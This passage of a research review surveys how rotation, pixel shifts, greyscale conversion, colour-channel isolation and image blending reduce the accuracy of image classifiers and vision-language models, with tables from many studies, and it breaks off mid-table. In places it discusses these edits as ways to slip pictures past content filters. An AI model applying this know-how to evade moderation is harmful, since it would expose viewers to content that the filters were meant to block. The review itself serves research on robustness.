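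Newer networks trained on far more data are not always more stable than ResNet-50. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images. Each test image was cropped from a slightly larger one, so a shift brought in a new row or column of real scenery, as a small camera movement would.

| Model | Label changed by a random one-pixel shift | Label changed by the worst one-pixel shift | Label changed by the worst shift of up to nine pixels |
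|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% |

Shifman and Weiss also report a larger figure, about 40%, for changes in the embedding rather than the label. They used each picture's embedding to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and checked whether the worst one-pixel shift changed the match. Since all the candidates belong to the same class, a different match doesn't mean that the model has mistaken the object for something else. The 40% figure is relevant to systems that search for near-copies of known pictures, but the label figures are more relevant to classifiers.

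### Upright photographs

A network can learn to ignore rotations and shifts if its training pictures contain enough of them, but photographers usually hold their cameras level and centre the subject. Azulay and Weiss found that nearly all of ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the face. Standard training does include random crops, which shift and resize the picture, but the networks learned to ignore these changes mainly in pictures that resembled the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical pictures, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time, even in the mildest test. Since training on shifted pictures helped so little with unusual ones, it is not surprising that networks trained on few tilted objects classify them badly.

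In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) avoided the corner and blur artefacts of rotating a photograph by using computer models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles, and drawing a new image for each pose on a plain background. Inception-v3, a Google network, correctly labelled 83% of the ordinary views. When the objects were placed at random angles and distances, the median object was labelled correctly in only 3.09% of its images. That figure overstates the effect of rotating a photograph, since the random poses include views from underneath and objects far from the camera. A change of 9.17 degrees in roll could be enough to cause a wrong label. This result is more relevant because, for an object facing the camera, roll is the same as rotating the photograph. The network did much better on balls, which look much the same from every side, as one would expect if orientation is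 the problem.

### Three ways to search for a bad angle

Engstrom and colleagues made the most thorough study of rotation as an attack. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of roughly 10% of the image's width or height, which they considered small enough to keep the images visually similar. The maximum shift was 3 pixels for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 24 pixels for ImageNet, whose images were 299 pixels wide. They filled the empty parts of the frame with black.

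Within these limits they compared three attackers. The first had full knowledge of the network and used gradients, starting from a random angle and shift and taking 200 small steps in the direction that most increased the network's error. The second needed only the network's answers and tried every combination of 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, 775 in total. The third tried ten random combinations and kept the one on which the network did worst.

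| Accuracy of a standard network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pictures | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random combination | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random tries | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient search did no better than a single random try, even with 200 steps and complete knowledge of the network. In contrast, gradient search reliably finds tiny, damaging changes to individual pixel values.

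A gradient search over rotations and shifts can easily get stuck because of how the network's error varies with the angle and the shift. Engstrom and colleagues plotted this error for several pictures and found many separate peaks, most of them low. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but wide flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. Earlier researchers had found that when an attacker changes pixel values, with hundreds of thousands of numbers to adjust, searches from different starting points reach similarly high errors. A rotation with a shift has only three numbers, which makes a gradient search more likely to get stuck but also makes it practical to try the whole range of combinations.

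A network can mislabel an image at one angle, label it correctly a few degrees further on, and mislabel it again after that, so an attacker can't assume that a larger rotation is more likely to fool it.

Rotations did more damage than shifts, as the design of the filters would suggest. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 45.0% with the worst of the 31 angles and no shift, and to 60.4% with the worst of the 25 shifts and no rotation. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 24.7% with rotation and 66.2% with shifts. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, since one is measured in degrees and the other in pixels, but a viewer would probably consider both mild.

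To check whether the lost corners explained the errors, Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around every picture, wide enough that no content left the frame, and trained new networks on the bordered pictures. The worst angle then reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 73.6% to 23.8%, a larger fall than without the border. Missing content is therefore not the main cause. The border may have added errors, because it was always upright in the training pictures. A related test showed that the filling affects accuracy even when nothing important is missing. Networks trained with black filling lost a significant amount of accuracy when the filling was a mirror image of the picture's edge, and so did networks trained with mirrored filling when the filling was black.

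### What ten tries are worth

On ImageNet, one random combination of rotation and shift lowered the network's accuracy by only about 13 points. Ten tries lowered it by 28 points and all 775 by 45, so ten tries achieve almost two thirds of the full grid's effect. On CIFAR-10 they achieve about four fifths. The full grid has lost most of its advantage over optimised attacks, because recent black-box methods need under 1,000 queries according to NIST, but ten tries still require very few queries.

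The ImageNet figures also show that pictures differ greatly in how easily they fail. A correctly labelled picture survives one random try with an average probability of about 0.83 (63.4/76.0). If every picture had this same probability, 16% of them (0.83¹⁰) would survive ten tries and accuracy would fall to about 12%, but it was 47.8%. Because many pictures survive all ten tries, an attacker who needs to get one particular picture past the classifier may have to change the edit after ten failures, whereas someone with a large collection can upload whichever pictures work.

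All of this assumes the 30-degree limit on rotation. Someone trying to get a picture past a filter has no reason to stay within that limit, since viewers can turn their phones to see the picture upright.

### Google's service and the street pictures

In *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images*, Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2019) rotated 100 street pictures through a full circle in steps of 3 degrees. They sent every version, about 12,000 images in all, to Google's commercial Cloud Vision service. They enlarged the frame and filled the added space with black so that no content was lost.

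Because the service returns a list of labels, the score measures how much of the original list remains after rotation. Each label for the original image has a weight equal to its confidence as a percentage of the sum of all the confidences. A label that also appears for the rotated image earns its full weight if its confidence is at least as high as before. If the confidence is lower, the weight shrinks in proportion. The percentage error is 100 minus the total weight earned.

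In their worked example, the original picture has eight labels whose confidences add up to 497. "Font" has a confidence of 78, so its weight is 15.69. The second picture also gets "font", but with a confidence of 71, so the label earns 15.69 × 71/78, or 14.28. Four other labels survive and three disappear. The total is 63.78 and the error is 36.22%. (The printed formula has a plus sign where the example divides. Only the division makes sense, because it keeps the score between 0 and 100.)

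Apte and colleagues found that small rotations reduced the number of high-confidence labels and that large rotations removed most of them. They plot the average error against the angle but don't give the averages as numbers, so the result is hard to compare with an escape rate.

The score has a more serious weakness, which they partly acknowledge. It counts an error even when the new label has a similar meaning to the one it replaces. One of their pictures changed from "landmark" to "architecture" after a turn of 120 degrees, and another changed from "metropolitan area" to "architecture" at 315 degrees. The new labels are less specific but not wrong, since a building can be both a landmark and architecture. Hosseini and colleagues, who required completely different labels, might not have counted these changes as successes. The score also ignores labels that appear only after the turn. If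 the service kept its original list and added "weapon", the error would still be zero.

Apte and colleagues' experiment shows that Google's labels in 2019 depended on orientation, but not that rotation made them wrong. Goodman and Wei's test of four commercial services is easier to interpret because every picture had one correct label, "cat". Apte and colleagues also built a network that, as a defence, turned pictures upright before the service received them.

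### Vision-language models on turned pictures

Models that answer questions about pictures have learned from far more images than the networks of 2017, but most of those images were probably upright too. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, asked such models how far a picture had been turned. They cropped photographs to squares, so that the shape of the frame gave nothing away, and removed any picture that looked much the same from every side. The model had to choose between 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees counter-clockwise. These are the results for the 50 pictures that people also judged:

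| Correct answers | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

The models almost always recognised upright pictures, and the larger ones usually recognised upside-down pictures, but none could reliably distinguish a counter-clockwise quarter turn from a clockwise one. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did no better when these were the only two choices. It answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of 300 pictures turned counter-clockwise and for 259 of 300 turned clockwise. Extra training on 1,000 other photographs raised the small Qwen model's accuracy on upside-down pictures to around 80%. On quarter turns, whenever its accuracy rose for one direction, it fell for the other.

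RotBench tests whether a model can name the angle of rotation, which is a different task from naming the object. These results therefore don't show that rotation fools the models. A classifier that ignored orientation completely would be immune to rotation and would also fail RotBench. The results are more informative about defences, because a model that can't tell how an image has been rotated can't be relied on to rotate it back.

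In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) measured how well eight models described bar charts, line plots and pie charts from scientific papers, before and after rotating the images 15 degrees and filling the empty corners with white. GPT-4o compared each description with one by human experts and deducted points from 100 for errors and omissions.

| Model | Original figure | Tilted by 15° | Loss |
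|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 70.2 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 72.0 | 18.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.4 | 60.6 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.8 | 65.3 | 15.5 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 62.2 | 43.7 | 18.5 |

Oamen and colleagues report an average loss of 19.4 points over all eight models. The average calculated from their printed scores is 18.4, perhaps because they scored 250 original figures but only 100 tilted ones. The better models lost about as much as the weaker ones. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25 steps lowered GPT-5.2's score by only 0.3 points. This agrees with Saxena and colleagues' finding that shape distortions did far more harm than noise, although a different noise strength or angle would change the comparison.

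The models mostly left things out, attached labels to the wrong parts of the figure or misdescribed its structure. If the frame kept its size, lost content may explain some of the omissions, since a 15-degree tilt cuts off about 10% of a square picture and the axis names are near the edge. Charts are also an unusually hard case for rotation, because reading a value means following a line from a bar to the axis, and a tilt disturbs that. Recognising a cat requires much less precision, so a 20-point loss in description quality can't be converted into an escape rate. The same models might still label nearly every tilted photograph correctly.

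## Keeping one colour channel and converting to greyscale

Unlike rotation, removing colour leaves every edge where it was. People can usually still tell what the picture shows, as they can with a black-and-white photograph. Goodman and Wei removed colour in two ways. Channel isolation keeps the red, green or blue channel and sets the other two to zero, while greyscale conversion replaces colour with shades of grey. They treat greyscale as a special case of the same attack, but the two edits give a network very different inputs.

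### The formulas and one orange pixel

Channel isolation keeps the values of a chosen channel $c$ and sets the rest to zero:

$$\hat{x}_{i,j,k} = \begin{cases} x_{i,j,k} & \text{if } k = c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Greyscale conversion computes one brightness value for each pixel from its red, green and blue values:

$$Y = 0.299\,R + 0.587\,G + 0.114\,B$$

The weights add up to 1 and roughly follow human vision, in which green looks brightest and blue darkest. Most networks take three-channel input, so researchers usually copy $Y$ into all three channels, as Geirhos and colleagues did.

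For an orange pixel with the values 230, 140 and 40, the three terms are 68.8, 82.2 and 4.6, and $Y$ is 156 after rounding. The last column gives the brightness of each edited pixel, calculated with the same formula.

| Edit | Red, green, blue | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 230, 140, 40 | 156 |
| Red only | 230, 0, 0 | 69 |
| Green only | 0, 140, 0 | 82 |
| Blue only | 0, 0, 40 | 5 |
| Greyscale | 156, 156, 156 | 156 |

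Converting to greyscale keeps the brightness but can turn different colours into the same grey. A vivid green with the values 0, 240 and 130 becomes 156, the same grey as the orange, so an orange lying on a leaf of that green would lose its outline.

The single-channel pictures differ greatly in brightness. White paper has a brightness of 76 in the red-only picture, 150 in the green-only one and 29 in the blue-only one. Ginger fur, skin and wood contain little blue, so they look almost black in the blue-only picture. The network doesn't weight the channels by brightness in this way, so keeping only blue may impair a person's recognition more than the classifier's.

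### What the network receives

Many open networks trained on ImageNet receive normalised values. The program divides each value by 255, subtracts the channel's average over the training pictures and divides by the channel's standard deviation. The usual averages are 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. An average value therefore enters the network as 0, but a red value of zero enters as

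$$\frac{0 - 0.485}{0.229} = -2.12$$

The figure is −2.04 for green and −1.80 for blue. Dark spots in ordinary photographs also reach these values, but keeping only one channel puts them at every pixel of the other two.

Some filters in a network's first layer compare colours. A simple one might subtract the normalised green value from the normalised red value. Here is its response to the orange pixel and to a mid-grey pixel with all three values at 128:

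| Edit | Orange pixel as the network receives it | Red minus green, orange pixel | Red minus green, grey pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.82, 0.42, −1.11 | 1.41 | −0.13 |
| Red only | 1.82, −2.04, −1.80 | 3.86 | 2.11 |
| Green only | −2.12, 0.42, −1.80 | −2.53 | −2.32 |
| Blue only | −2.12, −2.04, −1.11 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Greyscale | 0.55, 0.70, 0.91 | −0.14 | −0.13 |

After greyscale conversion, the filter responds to the orange pixel almost as it would to a grey one, so the network loses colour information but receives no false information. In the red-only picture, a plain grey wall produces a stronger red response than the orange did in the original, so later layers receive a strong red signal from the whole picture.

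Emptying two colour channels also weakens edges. If a filter adds up the brightness steps in all three channels, a grey boundary with a step of 80 in each channel gives 240 in the original and in greyscale, but only 80 when two channels are empty.

Converting an ordinary photograph to greyscale changes it much less than keeping only one colour channel. *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs* (2021) treats each channel of a picture as a long list of numbers and reports that, over 10,000 ImageNet pictures, two channels were on average about 12.5 degrees apart and differed in length by about 9%. Replacing one channel with a copy of another would therefore change it by roughly a quarter of its length, whereas setting it to zero removes all of it.

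A second measure supports this. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, compared how often each brightness level occurs in each channel before and after an edit. Across six image datasets, the difference was 0.04 to 0.10 for greyscale and 0.27 to 0.34 for photographic negatives. They did not measure channel isolation, but it would leave one channel unchanged and set every value in the other two to zero. This gives about two thirds of the highest possible difference, well above the figure for negatives.

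### Which classes depend on colour

A network relies on colour to recognise a class when colour reliably identified that class in training. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) converted the ImageNet validation pictures to greyscale and classified them with GoogLeNet. The score for prepared dishes fell by 67 points, for fruits by 60 and for vegetables by 43. It fell by only 3 points for wheeled vehicles and not at all for electronic equipment, whose training pictures came in many colours.

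Some manufactured objects were exceptions. Lifeboats lost 84 points, tennis balls 58 and lipsticks 42, because their training pictures had typical colours. The network had evidently learned to depend on a lifeboat's colour despite its distinctive shape.

The same work traced how GoogLeNet recognised strawberries. The most relevant unit in one of its middle layers responded to red objects, two others to dots and bumps, and a fourth to triangular natural objects. Neither greyscale nor unripe strawberries activated the first unit, so the network often mislabelled both.

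Swapping two colour channels changes an object's colours rather than removing them. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) lists accuracy by class for two swaps, green with blue and red with green. Averaged over both swaps, the network correctly classified 8% of school buses and 83% of minivans. Swapping red and green only shifts a school bus from orange-yellow to yellow-green, yet accuracy on school buses under that swap was 7%. Accuracy was 96% for dial telephones and zero for redbones, a breed of reddish hunting dog.

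People show a milder version of this pattern. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which colour helped people recognise natural objects such as fruit but made little difference for manufactured ones such as aeroplanes.

An attacker could therefore choose the edit to suit the subject. GoogLeNet's score for vehicles fell by 55 points after a quarter turn, but greyscale hardly affected scores for wheeled vehicles. Scores for produce fell little after rotation but sharply after conversion to greyscale. Face recognition seems to need little colour. *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) reports that deeper face-recognition networks trained only on greyscale pictures did about as well on colour test pictures as networks trained in colour, though a shallower one did worse.

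### Older networks on greyscale pictures

Converting pictures to greyscale reduces accuracy only modestly when averaged over many everyday classes. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* found that AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 lost 4.81% on average when choosing among 16 broad categories, against 1.88% for people, though only three people took the colour test. *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (2016) reports an accuracy loss of 5.2 to 5.8% for networks that took greyscale pictures as input. These results suggest that colour carries only a little information that a network can't find elsewhere in the picture.

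*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) reports a "very small" change from colour to greyscale for 76 pretrained networks. The study began with 88 networks but excluded 12 that scored below 50% on low-contrast greyscale images, so the result is reassuring about those 76 but is weaker evidence about networks in general.

The picture changes when the classes are narrow. Singh and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, trained it further on ordinary colour pictures from each collection, and then tested it on three versions of the test pictures:

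| Pictures | Original colours | Greyscale | Channels switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten broad classes (STL-10) | 88.1% | 80.6% | 73.5% |
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 88.5% | 72.1% | 61.6% |
| 102 kinds of flower | 97.4% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| 100 everyday classes (CIFAR-100) | 61.4% | 34.1% | 31.5% |
| 200 species of bird | 77.4% | 31.0% | 17.6% |

Wrong colours reduced accuracy more than missing colours did in every row. Without ImageNet pretraining, the network depended even more on colour, and its accuracy on greyscale flowers was only 16.9%. Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern in three other network designs, so the images and classes seem to matter more than the architecture. A filter that only detects cats should lose less accuracy than one that identifies the breed.

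### Removing and mixing channels

*A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) reports the closest large test of channel removal, which replaced one channel at a time with the average of the other two. A ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.7% with all channels intact to 56.5% with red replaced, 60.6% with blue replaced and 62.1% with green replaced. Channel isolation removes two channels and puts nothing useful in their place, so it would probably reduce accuracy more, but this experiment doesn't show how much more.

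Kantipudi, Dubey and Chakraborty (2020), in *Color Channel Perturbation Attacks for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, mixed the channels at random. The new red value is

$$R' = s \cdot \frac{\alpha_r R + \alpha_g G + \alpha_b B}{3} + b$$

where the three weights $\alpha$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and $s$ and $b$ adjust the overall brightness. Green and blue get their own weights, and the same nine weights apply to every pixel of a picture. With fresh weights for each picture, the results were:

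| Network and pictures | Original | Mixed channels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 77.6% |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 56.5% |
| ResNet18, Caltech256 | 66.7% | 41.6% |
| DenseNet121, Caltech256 | 64.8% | 38.6% |
| ResNet101, TinyImageNet | 59.2% | 26.7% |

The larger losses on Caltech256 and TinyImageNet may come partly from reduced contrast as well as from colour. On these datasets, $s$ was 1 and $b$ was 30. The weights average 0.5, so white becomes about 158 on average and black becomes 30, which halves the contrast. On CIFAR-10, $s$ was 2, so the average contrast stayed the same.

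The effect of this edit depends heavily on the random choice of channel weights. Kantipudi and colleagues ran 30 tests, each using one set of weights for all of CIFAR-10, and DenseNet121's accuracy ranged from 37.8% to 78.0%. An attacker who can test a few mixtures could therefore do much better than average.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Recent work on colour mostly concerns vision-language models, and most of it changes colours instead of removing them. In *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 such models on 493 pictures with multiple-choice questions whose answers did not depend on colour. They made nine recoloured versions of each picture by shifting the hue of the whole image, the object the question was about or the largest unrelated area. A model earned credit for a picture only if it answered correctly on the original and all nine versions.

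| Model | Correct on all ten versions |
|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-78B | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% |
| LLaVA-OV-0.5B | 38.7% |

This score is strict and is not an escape rate. A model that answered 92.5% of single pictures correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would get all ten versions right only 46% of the time. The score also counts pictures that a model already got wrong in their original colours. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score to 69.9%, so much of its weakness probably came from how it reached an answer rather than from what it could see.

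Liang and colleagues converted pictures to greyscale only for questions about colour, where a loss of accuracy is usually unavoidable. The exceptions were finding camouflaged objects and judging colour illusions, which most models did better in greyscale because the colours in those pictures were misleading. Removing colour can therefore help a classifier as well as harm it.

Indirect evidence suggests that current image networks cope with greyscale. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) gave greyscale pictures of objects to CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and two other networks, then trained a simple classifier to predict each object's usual colour from the networks' internal values. The classifier was right significantly more often than the 14% expected from always guessing the most common colour, though less often than with colour pictures. It could predict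 yellow from a grey picture of a banana only if the network had kept some information about what the object was.

Colourless images are also not unusual inputs for these models. Koddenbrock and colleagues used CLIP to distinguish eight kinds of X-ray and ultrasound image, and it was right 97% of the time. These images had no colour to begin with, so the result doesn't show how often CLIP would mislabel a photo of fruit salad converted to greyscale. Their list of image alterations includes an overall colour shift but not greyscale conversion or channel isolation.

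Researchers have hardly tested recent models on single-channel pictures. The closest published test appears to be a small one in astronomy. *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) describes a network that finds prominences, loops of glowing gas at the sun's edge. For 15 pictures, the researchers copied a single channel into all three. The network found real prominences only in the copies of the red channel. The blue channel preserved little beyond the brightest regions, so part of the failure came from missing content. The copies were also a kind of greyscale picture, because all three channels were equal. They lacked the two empty channels that make an isolated channel so unlike an ordinary photograph.

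## Blending in a second image

Blending overlays one picture on another, as if both were printed on transparent film. Goodman and Wei call this edit Image Fusion and present it as their own new attack. It needs no more code or knowledge than the other simple edits, but the attacker has to choose a second picture, and that choice affects both what the viewer sees and what the classifier returns.

### The formula and one pixel

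$$ADV = \alpha \cdot O + (1-\alpha) \cdot B$$

*O* is the original picture, *B* is the second picture, or background, and *ADV* is the result. The blending weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the original's share. The program applies the formula to every colour value. Suppose an orange pixel of a cat coincides with a blue pixel of the background:

| Blending weight | Red, green, blue | Appearance |
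|---|---|---|
| 1 (original only) | 200, 120, 40 | orange |
| 0.5 | 130, 110, 110 | reddish grey |
| 0.2 | 88, 104, 152 | greyish blue |
| 0 | 60, 100, 180 | blue |

Blending scales the original's contrast by $\alpha$. If pixel values differ by 80 across the cat's outline and the background is uniform there, the difference falls to 40 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and to 16 at $\alpha = 0.2$. An equally strong edge in the background keeps a difference of 64 at $\alpha = 0.2$, four times that of the cat's outline.

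### PSNR at each blending weight

The blend differs from the original by $(1-\alpha)(B-O)$. The mean squared error is therefore $(1-\alpha)^2$ times the error between the two source pictures, which gives

$$\text{PSNR}(ADV, O) = \text{PSNR}(B, O) - 20 \cdot \log_{10}(1-\alpha)$$

The logarithm is negative, so the last term raises the PSNR. The gain over showing the background alone is 1.9 dB at a weight of 0.2, 6.0 dB at 0.5 and 10.5 dB at 0.7.

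The starting PSNR depends on the pair of images. If two unrelated pictures have the same average colour, and each picture's pixel values have a standard deviation of 57 steps, the pictures typically differ by √2 · 57, or 81 steps, which is a PSNR of 10.0 dB. The three blends then have PSNRs of 11.9, 16.0 and 20.5 dB, and only the last is within the usual range of 20 to 40 dB.

PSNR also makes blending look milder than it is. Gaussian noise at 11.9 dB has a standard deviation of about 64 steps before clipping, only slightly more than the picture's 57. In the blend with the same PSNR, the background is four times as strong as the cat, because blending weakens the cat as well as covering it.

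### A busy background and the first layer

Goodman and Wei chose backgrounds with a lot of fine detail, which they expected to hide the original's structure much as noise does. The edge filter from the noise example shows how this could work. The filter only multiplies and adds, so its response to a blend is the weighted average of its responses to the two pictures. If its response to an edge of the cat is 80, giving the cat picture a weight of 0.2 reduces that response to 16 where the background is even. But if an opposite background edge with a response of −80 is in the same place, the blend's response is 0.2 · 80 − 0.8 · 80, or −48. The network's non-linear function then sets this to 0, and the cat's edge disappears from the filter's output. A detailed background has few even patches where the filter can still detect the cat's edges.

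As evidence, Goodman and Wei printed the first-layer outputs of VGG19 for a cat image blended at a weight of 0.2. The outputs contain much of the background's pattern, and Goodman and Wei conclude that the blend seriously damaged the cat's features. The outputs illustrate what the later layers receive, but they can't explain a wrong label, because the background would dominate the first layer of any such network at this weight, including one that labelled the image "cat". The blend also preserves the cat's information, since someone who had the background could subtract it and recover every pixel value of the original to within about 3 steps, the error that comes from rounding.

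In *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images*, a study of vision in people and networks, Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues (2018) blended pairs of ImageNet photographs at equal weights. At every layer of VGG19, they compared the network's activity for each blend with its activity for each source picture. In the first layers, the correlation was about 0.7 for the picture that VGG19 eventually chose as its label and 0.6 for the other. This gap grew sharply only in the last three layers, so the early layers slightly predicted the outcome but most of the choice came late. When the original has a weight of only 0.2, it is much weaker than the other picture from the start, so the first layer may matter more.

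Unlike noise, a blended-in photograph adds broad shapes that survive when a filter averages neighbouring pixels, as well as textures and objects that the network learned to recognise in training. Noise mainly hides the evidence for "cat", whereas a photograph of a wire fence also adds evidence for "fence". This may partly explain why noise filters and data augmentation hardly helped Goodman and Wei against blending.

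### When the background's label is correct

If a blended image is one fifth cat and four fifths fence, "fence" is arguably the correct label, but Goodman and Wei count it as an escape.

A common training method makes the objection precise. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, train networks on blends of randomly chosen pictures, using the same formula with the weight written as $\lambda$. They blend the labels in the same proportions:

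$$\tilde{y} = \lambda \, y_i + (1-\lambda) \, y_j$$

Each *y* is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. For a blend of 20% cat and 80% fence, the network learns to give "cat" a score of 0.2 and "fence" a score of 0.8. A network that had learned this perfectly would answer "fence" whenever the cat image's weight was below 0.5. Goodman and Wei would record each of those answers as an escape, even though they match the network's training.

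Proportional labels also make networks more accurate on ordinary pictures. In the longer of two training runs, mixup lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet from 23.6% to 22.1%. Zhang and colleagues also tested networks on blends, counting a prediction as a miss only if it matched neither source picture. The network trained with mixup had fewer misses.

The same rule would separate escapes whose labels fit the background from those whose labels fit neither picture. Goodman and Wei don't report this division. For one cat blended at 0.5, they note that none of the labels from Clarifai's service related to the cat, but they don't discuss whether the labels suited the background. The objection is weaker above 0.5, where the original makes up more of the blend and a label for the background is wrong even by mixup's standard. But their escape rates came close to 100% at weights of 0.1 to 0.2, where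 the objection is strongest.

The best reply is that a content filter shouldn't be judged by each image's share of the blend. A violent photograph blended with a picture of a fence is still violent as long as viewers can make out the violence, however strongly the fence shows. If they can, a filter that labels the blend "fence" has failed, even if the label is accurate. Whether the attack works therefore depends on what people can see. Goodman and Wei write that the naked eye can still recognise the cat at a weight of 0.2, but they report no test with viewers. They also knew what the picture showed, which makes a faint cat easier to find.

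### What people see in a blend

Gruber and colleagues tested human viewers, but only on blends that weighted both images equally. Each of 300 people saw 30 blends for a tenth of a second each and typed what they recognised. For VGG19, Gruber and colleagues counted a source picture as recognised if one of the network's top five labels for the blend was also among its top five for that picture alone. They repeated the count with the top two labels.

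| | Recognised one picture | Recognised both | Recognised neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.5% | 6.0% | 23.2% |
| VGG19, top five labels | 76.5% | 17.4% | 6.0% |
| VGG19, top two labels | 74.5% | 4.1% | 21.4% |

Adding half of the first column to the second gives the chance that a particular picture in the pair was recognisable. That chance is 41% for people, and 56% or 41% for VGG19 depending on the number of labels. People were no better than the network here, although they had easily beaten similar networks on noisy pictures. When people and VGG19 each recognised only one picture, it was the same one 79% of the time. An attacker needs them to differ, so that the viewer recognises the cat and the network recognises the background.

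The best single predictor of the winner was the picture's gradient, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ, which predicted 77% of the network's choices and 74% of people's. This supports using busy backgrounds, but also suggests that they hide the cat from people almost as well as from the classifier. A vivid background might suit an attacker better, since colourfulness helped to predict VGG19's choices but made little difference to people's.

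People would spend much longer than a tenth of a second on a picture they wanted to see, and Meinhardt, Meinhardt-Injac and Persike (2019), in *Orientation-invariance of individual differences in three face processing tasks*, allowed up to 2.5 seconds. They showed 314 students transparent overlays of a face and a scene, and asked them to judge the face as male or female, or the scene as indoors or outdoors. The picture the students had to ignore had an opacity of 35% or 65%, so the other had a blending weight of roughly 0.65 or 0.35. Accuracy fell at the lower weight, with effect sizes of 0.82 standard deviations for faces and 1.06 for scenes, both large by the usual conventions. Turning the overlay upside down reduced accuracy on faces by a further 11.3 points at the higher weight and 14.8 points at the lower one. Combining blending with rotation could therefore make the content harder for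 the audience to recognise, too.

Other evidence shows that people don't perceive blends in mixup's proportions. In an experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (Collins, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), 81 people estimated the share of each class in blends of two tiny CIFAR-10 pictures. They knew which two classes each blend contained. Their typical estimates followed an S-shaped curve that was steepest near equal weights. Their average confidence was 0.79 when one picture had a 90% share and 0.63 at equal weights. Estimates for individual blends could be far from the curve. For example, people judged one equal blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird. In an additional test with eight people, some gave weight to a class that was in neither picture. These results weaken the case for treating mixup's labels as the truth, but they don't show that people would notice a cat with a 20% share if nobody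 had mentioned one.

None of these experiments used full-size photographs at a weight of 0.2 under a finely detailed background, so the claim that the cat remains visible is untested. The results at equal weights give some reason to doubt it for ordinary backgrounds.

### Fine detail over broad shapes

The claim is more plausible if the background consists almost entirely of fine detail. Such a background adds little at low spatial frequencies, so it barely obscures the cat's broad shapes, although they have only a fifth of their original contrast. Squinting or stepping back blurs the detail and makes these shapes easier to see. However, the failure of the noise filters suggests that the backgrounds in the 2019 test also had broader shapes. Otherwise, a filter that removed the fine detail should have exposed the cat.

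The most relevant results for the models of 2025 and 2026 come from pictures with hidden content rather than from blended photographs. *SemVink* (2025) tested vision-language models on 112 generated scenes that concealed words or objects in their broad patterns. The models usually missed the hidden content at full size, but shrinking the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels raised accuracy above 99%. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, found the same effect in newer commercial models. They made 300 pictures in which thin, sharp letters spelled one phrase and soft shading in the same place spelled another. These are the shares of phrases that people and three of the six models read without a single mistake, after a prompt had told the models about both layers:

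| | Sharp letters, 512 pixels | Soft letters, 512 pixels | Soft letters, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.7% | 1.0% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.0% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

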